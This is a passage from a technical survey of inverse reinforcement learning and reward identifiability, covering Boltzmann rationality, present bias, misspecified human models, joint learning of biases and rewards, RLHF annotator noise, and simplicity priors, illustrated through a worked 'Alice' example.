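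The program could still prepare for the worst case. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies the robust approach to decisions. For each possible value of the identified quantities, the decision-maker finds the largest loss that any compatible value of the unidentified quantities could cause, then averages these losses using the posterior for the identified quantities. The decision then no longer depends on the prior that data cannot revise. But the choice can depend on a term in the loss that the decision does not affect, so the paper also includes a version based on regret. For an observer who already knows Alice's policy, there is nothing to average over, and the regret version reduces to the earlier hedge between a reward and its mirror image.

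A method that allows every prior also allows priors that nobody holds. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) make this objection to Giacomini and Kitagawa's earlier method, noting that its set of priors is huge and includes some that give an extreme scenario a probability of 1. In *Discussion of “Estimation under Ambiguity”*, Bonhomme (2019) warns that a worst case over a large class of priors may be uninformative, and adds that researchers often use prior information precisely because the data alone provide too little information.

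In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) propose a compromise between using a single prior and using all of them. The analyst picks a benchmark prior and considers only priors within a certain distance of it. The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the benchmark for Alice is 0.55, a distance of 0.01 gives a range from about 0.48 to 0.62, and a distance of 0.1 gives a range from about 0.33 to 0.77. These ranges show how sensitive a decision is to modest doubts about the prior. Even the narrower one includes values on both sides of 0.5, so it wouldn't settle whether to pursue X. A benchmark of 0.9 with a distance of 0.01 would settle it, but Alice's behaviour gives no reason to prefer that benchmark.

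## Limited families of rationality models and the assumptions that identify the reward

In practice, researchers rarely put a prior over all possible rationality models. They choose one model, or a family with a few adjustable constants, and give every other model zero probability. The observed choices then often determine the reward. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that every reward fits every policy, because the theorem allows any rationality model. The important questions in each case are which exclusion makes the reward identifiable and whether any behaviour could show that the exclusion was a mistake.

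### A choice rate of 73 per cent

Suppose Alice chooses repeatedly between A and B and takes A 73 per cent of the time. If $d$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and $c$ is the Boltzmann constant, then

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-cd}}$$

A rate of 73 per cent means that $cd=1$. The constant and the difference could be 1 and 1, 0.5 and 2, or −1 and −1. The last pair describes someone who wants B more but tends to choose whatever she wants less. Watching more choices makes the estimate of the product more precise but doesn't help separate its two factors.

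Modellers nearly always require $c$ to be positive, and this requirement alone settles that Alice prefers A. Allowing negative constants would not change how well the model fits, so no record of these choices can test the requirement. Fixing $c$ at 1 also settles how much she prefers A, and her choices can't test that assumption either.

An assumption about part of the reward can also identify the rest. If Alice takes two pounds over one pound 73 per cent of the time, and we assume that she values each pound at 1, then $c$ must be 1, including its sign. If she then takes tea over coffee 88 per cent of the time, $cd$ is 2 and tea is worth two pounds more to her. This calculation assumes that she wants money, and that she is as careful with drinks as with money.

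Even with $c$ fixed, the formula does not explain why Alice sometimes takes B. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, she always chooses what is best for her, and the apparent randomness comes from passing tastes that the observer can't see. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats it as error. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead assumes that the agent likes to vary its actions.

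Both interpretations fit her choosing A 73 per cent of the time, but they have different implications for how to help her. Suppose A is worth 1 more on average and a program makes her take A every time. If her choices of B were errors, she gains about 0.27 per choice. If she chose B because she preferred it at the time, she loses about 0.31 per choice, because the program overrides her only when B is better.

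### Sequences of choices

When actions affect the future, a choice reflects both its immediate reward and the value of its later consequences. Economists call models of such behaviour *dynamic discrete choice* models. *Comments on “Identification and Semiparametric Estimation ...”* (Daljord, Nekipelov and Park, 2019) credits Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that choices do not determine both a person's utility and their discount factor.

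Fixing the discount factor is not enough to identify the reward. A problem with ten situations and three actions in each has 30 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so they provide only 20 independent numbers. Analysts usually supply the other ten by assuming the reward of one action in each situation, called the *anchor action*. If the analyst also knows the discount factor, the form and scale of the noise, and what the person expects to happen after each action, then the choices determine the remaining 20 rewards.

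Some anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues on people who read fiction in paid instalments. Readers can always stop, and the study assigns stopping a reward of zero because someone who has left the story gets nothing more from it. For Alice, the corresponding anchor would be that rest is worth zero in every situation. If she actually enjoys rest more when the deadline is far away, the estimated rewards will be wrong, although the model will still reproduce her behaviour perfectly. Only some of its predictions about how she would act in changed circumstances will still be correct.

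Instead of using anchors, a method can restrict what the reward depends on. In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust recount, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant by two methods and then disabled two of its legs. One method had learned a reward that was mixed up with the mechanics of the intact body, and its ant failed completely. The other was designed to separate the reward from those mechanics, and its ant learned to crawl. The proof that this separation works assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome, and that the reward depends only on the situation. The second assumption is false for an agent that dislikes effort, because its reward also depends on the action it takes.

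Many methods in machine learning rest on an even stronger, unstated assumption. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a common maximum-entropy method in effect treats the agent as short-sighted. The method assigns a high immediate reward to actions the agent is likely to take, even if the agent takes them for what they lead to later.

### Several environments, discount factors or a deadline

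Cao and colleagues give an exact account of what one environment leaves open. They assume that the agent is optimal apart from Boltzmann noise of known scale $\lambda$, and that the observer knows its discount factor $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities $T$. For any function $v$ that assigns a value to each situation, exactly one reward reproduces the policy $\pi$ and makes $v$ the agent's true value function:

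$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

In the problem with ten situations, the ten missing numbers are the ten values of $v$.

Suppose the observer also sees the agent's policy in a second environment, where actions have different consequences, or sees the policy of a second agent with the same reward and a different known discount factor. The formula must give the same 30 rewards for both policies. Setting the two expressions for each reward equal gives 30 equations in 20 unknowns, the ten values of $v$ for each policy. If the environments or discount factors differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

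Adding environments does not always help identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition for failure in terms of bonuses that cancel along every route. Suppose that adding one such bonus to the true reward in the first environment, and another in the second, produces the same altered reward both times. The true and altered rewards then lead to the same policy in each environment, so observing the two policies can't distinguish them. For example, a commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Her decision has no effect on the weather, so a bonus for sunny days would not change what she decides. Observing her in a rainier city would not reveal how much she likes sunshine either. Even when the condition for success holds, the equations may be so nearly redundant that small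 errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

A deadline can replace the second environment. As it approaches, the same situation recurs with fewer steps left, which helps to separate immediate from future reward. Cao and colleagues show that this works if the reward stays the same at every step, the observer knows the reward at the end, the agent can reach every situation in the same number of steps, and its actions have sufficiently varied consequences. Someone who always alternates between office days and home days cannot reach both in the same number of steps. Adding a reward to office days, and a penalty to home days that is larger by enough to offset discounting, would not change her behaviour.

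All these results assume that the agent pursues its reward rather than avoids it. A second environment or a deadline removes the ambiguity about future value, but the negated reward, paired with a model of an agent that avoids reward, would still fit the same behavior. The reward's sign therefore comes from the assumption that the agent pursues it, as it did in the choice between A and B.

### Present bias and utility together

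A more realistic family allows one particular departure from steady discounting. In *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, a person multiplies rewards by a factor $\delta$ for each step into the future, and multiplies everything that isn't immediate by a further factor $\beta$. A $\beta$ below 1 means present bias, which would explain Alice's procrastination. (Whether this counts as an error is a separate question.)

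Suppose Alice works on a given day with probability 27 per cent, so that the logarithm of her odds of working is −1. Resting has a utility of 0 and working has an immediate utility $u$. Working also improves her situation tomorrow by an amount $G$, which the observer can calculate from her choices on the last day. With Boltzmann noise of scale 1, her odds are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{work})}{P(\text{rest})}=u+\beta\delta\,G$$

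If $G$ is 4, each assumption about the weight $\beta\delta$ gives a different utility:

| Weight on tomorrow, $\beta\delta$ | Utility of working today, $u$ | Utility plus tomorrow's full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 1 |

In the first row, she hates the work and is right to avoid it. In the last row, she dislikes it less and would be better off doing it if tomorrow counted in full. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove the general result that for every pair of $\beta$ and $\delta$, exactly one set of utilities fits the choices.

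They break the tie with *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that two situations have the same immediate utility but different consequences. Suppose that on another day work is equally unpleasant, $G$ is 8, and Alice works 73 per cent of the time. Her log odds of working have risen by 2 while the gain has risen by 4, so $\beta\delta$ must be 0.5 and $u$ must be −3. This calculation depends on the assumption that work is equally unpleasant on both days. If the library was also quieter on the second day, the calculation attributes part of the effect of the quiet to her patience.

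Separating $\beta$ from $\delta$ requires at least two such restrictions, a longer horizon, and the assumption that Alice is *sophisticated*, meaning that she correctly foresees her own future present bias. Abbring and colleagues show that two restrictions usually leave a finite number of possible pairs, and that this number depends on how many periods or situations there are. But in their simulations of a three-period model where only one pair fits, the estimates of the product $\beta\delta$ are precise, while those of $\beta$ and $\delta$ individually are not. The two factors are nearly interchangeable in the equations, so an observer would need an enormous amount of data to tell impatience from present bias.

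Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for *preference reversals* instead. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day over one in a year. They also suggest looking for evidence that people limit their own future options for no immediate benefit, for example by locking up savings.

Attempts to identify present bias from choices had already led to a dispute. In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang used exclusion restrictions to study present bias in women's decisions about mammograms. Their model also allowed people to be partly naive, meaning they underestimate their own future bias. They claimed that almost every data set the model could generate would determine all its parameters.

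Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, reply that the proof doesn't support this claim. Fang and Wang's model has more equations than unknowns, and their proof applies a theorem about such systems. If the theorem's conditions hold, almost all conceivable data fit no parameter values at all. The data that the model can generate are therefore exceptions, and the theorem doesn't show whether they determine the parameters. Abbring and Daljord give two small examples to show that either is possible. In one, two measurements both equal an unknown $a$, so any data from the model determine $a$. In the other, three measurements all equal $a_1+a_2$, so the data never determine $a_1$ and $a_2$ separately, even though there are three equations for two unknowns.

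This objection seems decisive against the proof, but it leaves open whether the model itself is identifiable. Abbring and colleagues think it may be. Later work has not always distinguished whether the proof is valid from whether the model is identifiable. For example, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) still lists Fang and Wang among those who show identification, although its own model assumes a sophisticated agent and a finite horizon.

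### Changing wants, learning agents and unknown beliefs

Cao and colleagues' result about deadlines requires the reward to stay the same over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, let the reward change at every step, which adds a new set of unknown values each time. Among all the rewards that fit the behaviour, they choose one that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour before starting another. They prove that it finds the minimum number of changes. A second method looks for rewards that combine as few underlying features as possible.

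Both methods assume a maximum-entropy agent whose noise has a constant scale. If Alice's wants stay the same but her self-control fails on Thursday, the algorithm has to record a change in what she wants. Minimising the number of changes also doesn't guarantee a unique reward, because several constant rewards can fit the same interval and the algorithm may pick any of them.

Someone who is still learning what they like presents a different difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before finding that they like thrillers. The service sees what the user picks but not how much they enjoyed it. The paper compares two assumptions about such a user.

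The weaker assumption is that the user is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. The service can then learn which option is best by predicting a reward for whatever the user chose last. But it can't learn the reward itself, because if thrillers are worth 1, a user who always watches thrillers has no regret whether comedies are worth 0.9 or 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every method of inference there is some no-regret learner for whom its errors never shrink to zero.

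The stronger assumption is that the user makes Boltzmann choices with a known constant, based on estimates of the reward that converge to the truth. The long-run frequencies of the choices then reveal the reward, up to an added constant. Under this assumption, a user who still watches comedies fairly often must value them nearly as much as thrillers. This more rigid account of the user's mistakes recovers more of the reward because the frequency of inferior choices measures how inferior they are.

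These results also assume that the observer knows what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions, or that its beliefs become accurate. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the reward is known, the observer can instead infer the agent's beliefs from its behavior. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes the players want only to win the game and infers from their serves how likely they think each serve is to succeed.

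Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that not knowing an agent's beliefs can make its choices unpredictable, even if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer can see its reward. They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts what each does to patients' blood pressure and outcomes. Suppose doctors give the patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that match everything observed so far. In the first, the new treatment's average outcome is 0.8 against 0.2 for the old one, and in the second it is 0.4 against 0.8. An observer can't know which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

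In other cases behaviour does rule out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when it can. But the example shows that identifying a reward is not enough to predict behaviour in a new setting. An observer who guesses an agent's beliefs wrongly can also infer the wrong reward. For example, a patient who refuses a drug may not want to recover, or may think the drug doesn't work.

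### What a wrong family costs

All the families above are simplifications, so it matters how much the inferred reward changes when the assumed model is slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) ask how a person's true behaviour can differ from the assumed model before the inferred reward leads to different conclusions about what is best for them.

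With the Boltzmann model, an analyst who assumes the wrong constant can still rank outcomes and gambles correctly, but only if the constant is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If Alice's constant is always 1 and the analyst assumes 2, all her estimated rewards are halved and the rankings stay the same. Suppose instead that her constant is 1 when she is rested and chooses between A and B, but 0.2 when she is tired and chooses between B and C. She takes A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 62 per cent of the time. The true differences in reward are 1 and 2.5, but an analyst who assumes a constant of 1 throughout will estimate 1 and 0.5. The analyst will then wrongly conclude that an even gamble between A and C is better for Alice than a certain B.

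Skalse and Abate find no such tolerance for a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. The table for Alice's paper shows why: if her true weight on tomorrow is 0.5, assuming a weight of 1 reverses the advice on whether she should work. The error in her estimated utility is four times the error in the weight, because tomorrow's gain is 4. Assuming a weight of 0.6 would put her utility at −3.4 instead of −3 and still give the right advice, but any weight above 0.75 would reverse it.

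Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Suppose that one of two roads home leads over a cliff and is worse than the other by 1,000. A Boltzmann chooser with constant 1 would practically never take it. If a real driver takes it once in a thousand trips through inattention, the model's probability for that choice is off by only 0.001, but the analyst will infer a difference of $\log 999$, or about 6.9. A system that relied on this figure would accept a one-in-ten chance of the cliff road for a gain of 1. More data would make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure. After a million trips, the analyst would be 95 per cent sure that the difference was between 6.8 and 7.0.

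Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also give conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The main one is a form of log-concavity, which gives the likelihood a definite peak, so a small change in behaviour can't move the best estimate far. In the choice between A and B, the corresponding condition is that the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. If the true and assumed rates both lie between 10 and 90 per cent, an error of one percentage point changes the estimate of $cd$ by at most about 0.11.

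So a roughly correct model is good enough for choices where people often pick either option. It is least reliable about options people almost never take, including the disasters that a system most needs to avoid. Experiments have tried to reduce the model's error by learning people's biases from data, but they also need a family of models to learn within.

### Zero probability as a prior

Some exclusions can be tested. When Cao and colleagues combine two environments, there are more equations than unknowns, so there may be no reward that explains both policies. In that case, the analyst knows that something in the family is wrong, but can't tell from this result alone whether the agent's wants or noise changed between the environments or its beliefs were false. Exclusion restrictions can be tested in the same way if there are enough of them.

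Other exclusions provide only enough information to produce an answer, not to check it. Examples are the assumptions that the Boltzmann constant is positive and that rest is worth zero. Abbring and colleagues call their own version of the zero assumption substantive, and say that the choices they observe could never reject it.

Leaving a model out of the family gives it zero probability, which is the strongest possible prior against it. Suppose one observer gives the anti-rational Alice a probability of one in a thousand, and another leaves her out. Alice's choices alone will never change either probability. If another kind of evidence were 10,000 times more probable on the anti-rational account, the first observer would raise that account's probability to about 91 per cent, but the second would keep it at zero however strong the evidence.

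## Experiments that learn biases and rewards together

Several research groups have tried to learn a person's biases from data instead of assuming them. To check their results, they compare the inferred reward with the true one. In most of their experiments the subjects are computer programs, and the true reward is the one the researchers gave them. Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so studies of human choices use a substitute, such as other people's judgements or an answer key. Every experiment also needs an assumption that separates bias from reward. When one group removed its assumption, the inferred reward became nearly useless.

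### Human judgement as the standard

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and weakness for temptation together. In their example, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. In one episode, the walker starts along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but eats at a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the same chain is closer to the start, so the route makes little sense for someone who wanted doughnuts all along. In a second episode, the walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

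The model assumes Boltzmann choice and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards. The observer doesn't know these rewards, the discount constant $k$, the amount of noise or the walker's beliefs about which restaurants are open. The observer also doesn't know whether the walker discounts hyperbolically at all or foresees temptation. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown an independent uniform prior over a limited range. The prior doesn't allow a negative Boltzmann constant, so a walker who seeks out the food they like least has zero prior probability.

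Under the model, the first episode implies that the walker either chooses very noisily or failed to foresee the temptation. If the walker failed to foresee it, the café must be worth more to them than the doughnuts, or they would not have set off towards it. It can't be worth much more, or they would have resisted.

In a further test, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A version of the model that left out time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The 0.59 figure also depends on the prior over noise, and rises as that prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

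Evans and colleagues had no true reward to check the model against, so they showed the same three episodes to 50 people, 27 of whom (54 per cent) thought the walker preferred the café. This is weak support for the model, because the reported margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split. The share of people who reach a conclusion also doesn't measure how confident one observer is in it.

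Two other experiments are more informative. In the first, 120 people saw the walker go to the café in earlier episodes, then rated explanations of the new ones. They rated yielding to temptation and avoiding it highest. In the second, 71 people who had not seen the earlier episodes wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three. The model seems to capture how people interpret simple behaviour. But if people share a mistaken assumption about one another, a model that agrees with them shares it too. Evans and colleagues name a better standard as a priority for later work.

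### Known rewards and near-optimal starts

Shah's post *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes the method of Evans and colleagues as one for observers who already have an exact model of human mistakes. This is slightly unfair, since the method estimates how strong the discounting is. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to assume less about those mistakes. Their rationality model was a neural network that took a map and a reward function as inputs.

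Their demonstrators were programs moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, but only one of these took its future temptations into account when planning. Another planned only a few steps ahead, one overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators in total.

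Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in every grid, and so trained one network on all the grids. Shah told Filan that this works rather like a simplicity prior, because neural networks tend towards simple functions. It does not exclude the double negative, in which the demonstrator avoids the opposite of the true reward, so the method needed a further assumption. Shah and colleagues tried two:

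- In the first version, they knew the true reward in 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations. The network learned the biases from these. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would explain the other 1,000.
- In the second version, they knew none of the rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the biased demonstrations.

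They scored each inferred reward by finding the optimal plan for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned. They also measured how often each network and its inferred rewards predicted the demonstrator's next action after the walls moved. The table gives averages over the twelve demonstrators.

| Training of the network | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
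| To imitate an optimal planner | 67.0% | 59% |
| To imitate a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 59% |
| On tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
| Jointly with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 61% |
| Jointly with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% | 69% |

The method in the last row makes neither assumption. It predicted all twelve demonstrators better than the other methods did, but the rewards it learned were nearly worthless. Choosing among the five methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that learned the worst rewards. In his post, Shah warns that joint learning without such assumptions is likely to find the negative of the true reward, but here the score was close to zero. He told Filan that a random reward would score about the same, because the true rewards were roughly symmetric between good and bad.

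Knowing some of the rewards helped less than Shah had expected. It raised the score from about 76 to about 99 per cent for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, but did worse than the near-optimal start for the overconfident demonstrators. Shah and colleagues think this is because most of their demonstrators were close to optimal, so the second assumption was true of them. None of the twelve worked against its own reward. If one had, a start near optimal planning would presumably have favoured the negated reward, and the method could not have detected the error.

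The near-optimal start acts as a prior, but nobody chose its strength explicitly. Filan pointed out that the strength depends on settings such as the length of training and the step size of each update. Shah replied that starting from an optimal planner was the first approach that occurred to him, and agreed that an explicit penalty for departing from optimality would be easier to control.

When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner that assumed optimality earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the flexible network trained on known rewards earned 86.9 per cent. The exact planner did better even with the hyperbolic discounter that failed to foresee temptation, earning 96.1 per cent against 91.1. Finding the best square mattered most in these grids, and a biased demonstrator who eventually gets there still reveals where it is. But when the demonstrator had ordinary Boltzmann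 noise, the exact planner's score fell to 8.7 per cent.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use no rationality model in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They train a network on tasks with known rewards to infer reward directly from behaviour. They report a near-maximum score on Shah's benchmark, which suggests that much of the earlier loss came from the planning network and not from the biases. In simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were. With enough data, it approaches the best possible Bayesian estimate, provided that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data.

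That condition matters because the training data provide the conditional prior, which behaviour alone can never revise. Suppose that, among the training tasks showing a certain path through a grid, the person taking it values the last square at 1 in 80 per cent of tasks and at −1 in the other 20 per cent. A network that minimises squared error will predict 0.6 for that square. If the split were even, it would predict 0 for the same path. A network trained with known rewards can therefore learn how often each reward leads to a given action, which it couldn't learn from unlabelled behaviour, but only for the population that produced the training data.

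### Biases that make behaviour more informative

A bias can also help the observer. In the film service example, Boltzmann noise reveals how much worse the inferior options are, which perfectly rational choices would not.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested whether other biases have this effect. They altered a standard method for computing optimal plans, one part at a time, to produce optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion, short-sightedness and several other biases. They simulated each bias at various strengths in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards. The observer knew the type of bias and its strength, and used exact Bayesian updating. Given enough data, the observer inferred the reward better from biased behaviour than from a rational person's behaviour for at least one strength of every bias except the one based on loss aversion.

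They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver gave about as much information as narrowing four equally probable rewards to two.

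These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the observer assumed Boltzmann choice instead, inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. But in many cases, assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming Boltzmann choice, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. A rough idea of how people err may therefore be enough to improve inference. The results are less help if we are unsure whether people pursue their rewards at all, since the simulated agents all did.

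### A constant for each worker or question

Most recent studies keep the Boltzmann model and let its constant vary. One reason is that companies pay large numbers of people to compare pairs of language model outputs, and some of these workers click at random to earn more.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) jointly estimate a constant for each worker and the rewards of the items, without questions whose answers are known. The constant ranges from −1, for an adversarial worker who systematically prefers the worse item, to 1, for an ideal worker. They report that the method copes well with large numbers of random and adversarial workers in real and synthetic data.

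As with a single chooser, the comparisons determine only the product of the constant and the difference in reward. Shejole and colleagues centre the rewards on zero and fix their typical size, which settles the scale but not the sign. Suppose two workers choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and a third chooses B over A equally often. Either A is better by 1 and the third worker is adversarial, or B is better by 1 and the first two are. The rewards are the same size in both cases, so choosing between them requires something further, such as a prior or starting estimates that favour positive constants. The comparisons show only which workers agree with each other, so calling the minority adversarial assumes that most workers are trying to answer well.

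Other methods obtain the sign in different ways. Shejole and colleagues note that an earlier method, Crowd-BT, needed questions with known answers to set its starting estimates of each worker's competence, much as Shah's first version needed known rewards. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each worker a level of commitment from 0 (answers at random) to 1 (follows the ideal preference), which excludes adversarial workers by assumption.

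The constant can also vary within a single person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives every feature of every question its own non-negative constant. A robot might show someone two ways of carrying a cup and ask them to think only about spills. It would then set the constant for speed to zero, so the answer would not affect its estimate of how much they value speed. The robot assumes that people attend to what it asks them to, instead of learning the constants from their answers.

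Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, instead try to infer from someone's actions what they were paying attention to. They demonstrate this at scale in real driving scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, but the drivers are trained programs, so the attention that the method estimates is artificial.

### A constant for each answer

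Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a reward inferred from people's comparisons of its answers. The usual method gives every comparison the same constant. Earlier work varied it by worker, by type of feedback (a comparison, a demonstration or a correction) or by how difficult the question seemed. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it with the answer that the person chose. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The constant is then

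$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ determines how sharply the constant falls around it.

Suppose three of four people prefer a biased answer to a correct one. If all four comparisons have a constant of 1, the best-fitting rewards put the biased answer ahead by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Now suppose $k$ is 10, $\theta$ is 0.5, and the judge gives the three biased choices a $D$ of 0.9 and the other choice 0.1. The constants become about 0.02 and 0.98, and the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 3.6. If the judge's estimates were reversed, the biased answer would lead by more than 1.1.

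Horter and colleagues simulated biased feedback instead of using human annotators. They took about 29,000 multiple-choice cases from a dataset designed to test language models for biases, and treated the least biased option in each, by the dataset's own measure, as correct. To simulate the bias, they marked the most biased option as preferred three times out of four. Before training on this feedback, the original model chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Models trained with a fixed constant chose it less than 2 per cent of the time, and random constants did no better. With the varying constant, accuracy was 67.6 per cent, or 53.5 per cent when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one.

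Almost all of the improvement depended on how accurately the judge identified the biases. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the trained model improved on the fixed constant by more than 80 percentage points. For the four it identified with less than 55 per cent accuracy, which is close to guessing, the improvement was at most one point.

The judge could also consistently get the direction of some biases wrong, scoring the biased answer as the unbiased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find these cases and reverse the judge's scores. They used the answer key again to choose $k$ and $\theta$. This is little labelled data, but it determines which answers count as mistakes. Using it also seems inconsistent with their statement that the system had no "privileged information about the bias".

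"Correct" here means matching the answer key. In one well-known problem, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first can't be more probable than the second. The right answer follows from probability theory and doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The figure of 67.6 per cent therefore measures how often the trained model gives the answer in the key, not how well the inferred reward matches the wishes of the people who would supply the comparisons.

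### Known rewards for real people

Chan and colleagues simulated their subjects instead of asking real people what they want and scoring a method against the replies. They explain that the replies may be biased too, so an experimenter with the wrong idea of those biases could get a good score and still be wrong about what people want.

The alternative is to give people a task with a clear goal. Schwarzer and colleagues list several studies that did this and then estimated how noisily people choose, or how they believe their actions work. One of these studies, Milliken and Hollinger (2017), estimated drivers' skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. That assumption is hard to dispute, but the experimenters supplied it rather than inferring it from the driving.

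Money is a less certain guide, because a second pound may be worth less to someone than the first. Filan mentions an experimental design that avoids this problem by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so in expected utility they are worth twice as much as one. The design fixes the unit of reward but still assumes that people prefer a ticket to nothing.

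Even if the goal is certain, what a method learns from such a task has to apply to other tasks. Shah and colleagues call their assumption of a constant bias across tasks very strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem. If Alice plays a maze game for lottery tickets, her moves may show how far ahead she plans in mazes. To interpret her eight days of rest before the deadline, an observer would have to assume that she plans her work the same way, which her score in the game can't test. Simulated demonstrators satisfy the assumption because their programmers gave them the same bias in every task. Recovering their rewards shows that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not that those assumptions hold for Alice.

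## Simplicity as a neutral prior

Behaviour can't distinguish between compatible pairs, so the choice between them depends on the prior. The natural first candidate is a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Its definition doesn't refer to what people want or how they err, and scientists in every field rely on some version of it. It also solves a similar problem elsewhere in learning theory.

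That problem comes from the *No Free Lunch* theorems, according to which no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose that all sequences of twenty zeros and ones are equally likely. Someone who has seen nineteen digits alternating 0, 1, 0, 1 has no reason to expect the pattern to continue, because the sequence that continues it and the one that breaks it are equally likely. The difficulty disappears if shorter descriptions are more probable, since "alternate 0 and 1" is shorter than "alternate 0 and 1, but end with two zeros". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, the original version of their paper, agree that simplicity generally helps but argue that it doesn't help with human values.

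### Description length

The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the full list. If $K_L(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ in the programming language $L$, the prior is

$$P(x)\;\propto\;2^{-K_L(x)}$$

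Each extra bit halves the probability, so a hypothesis that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable.

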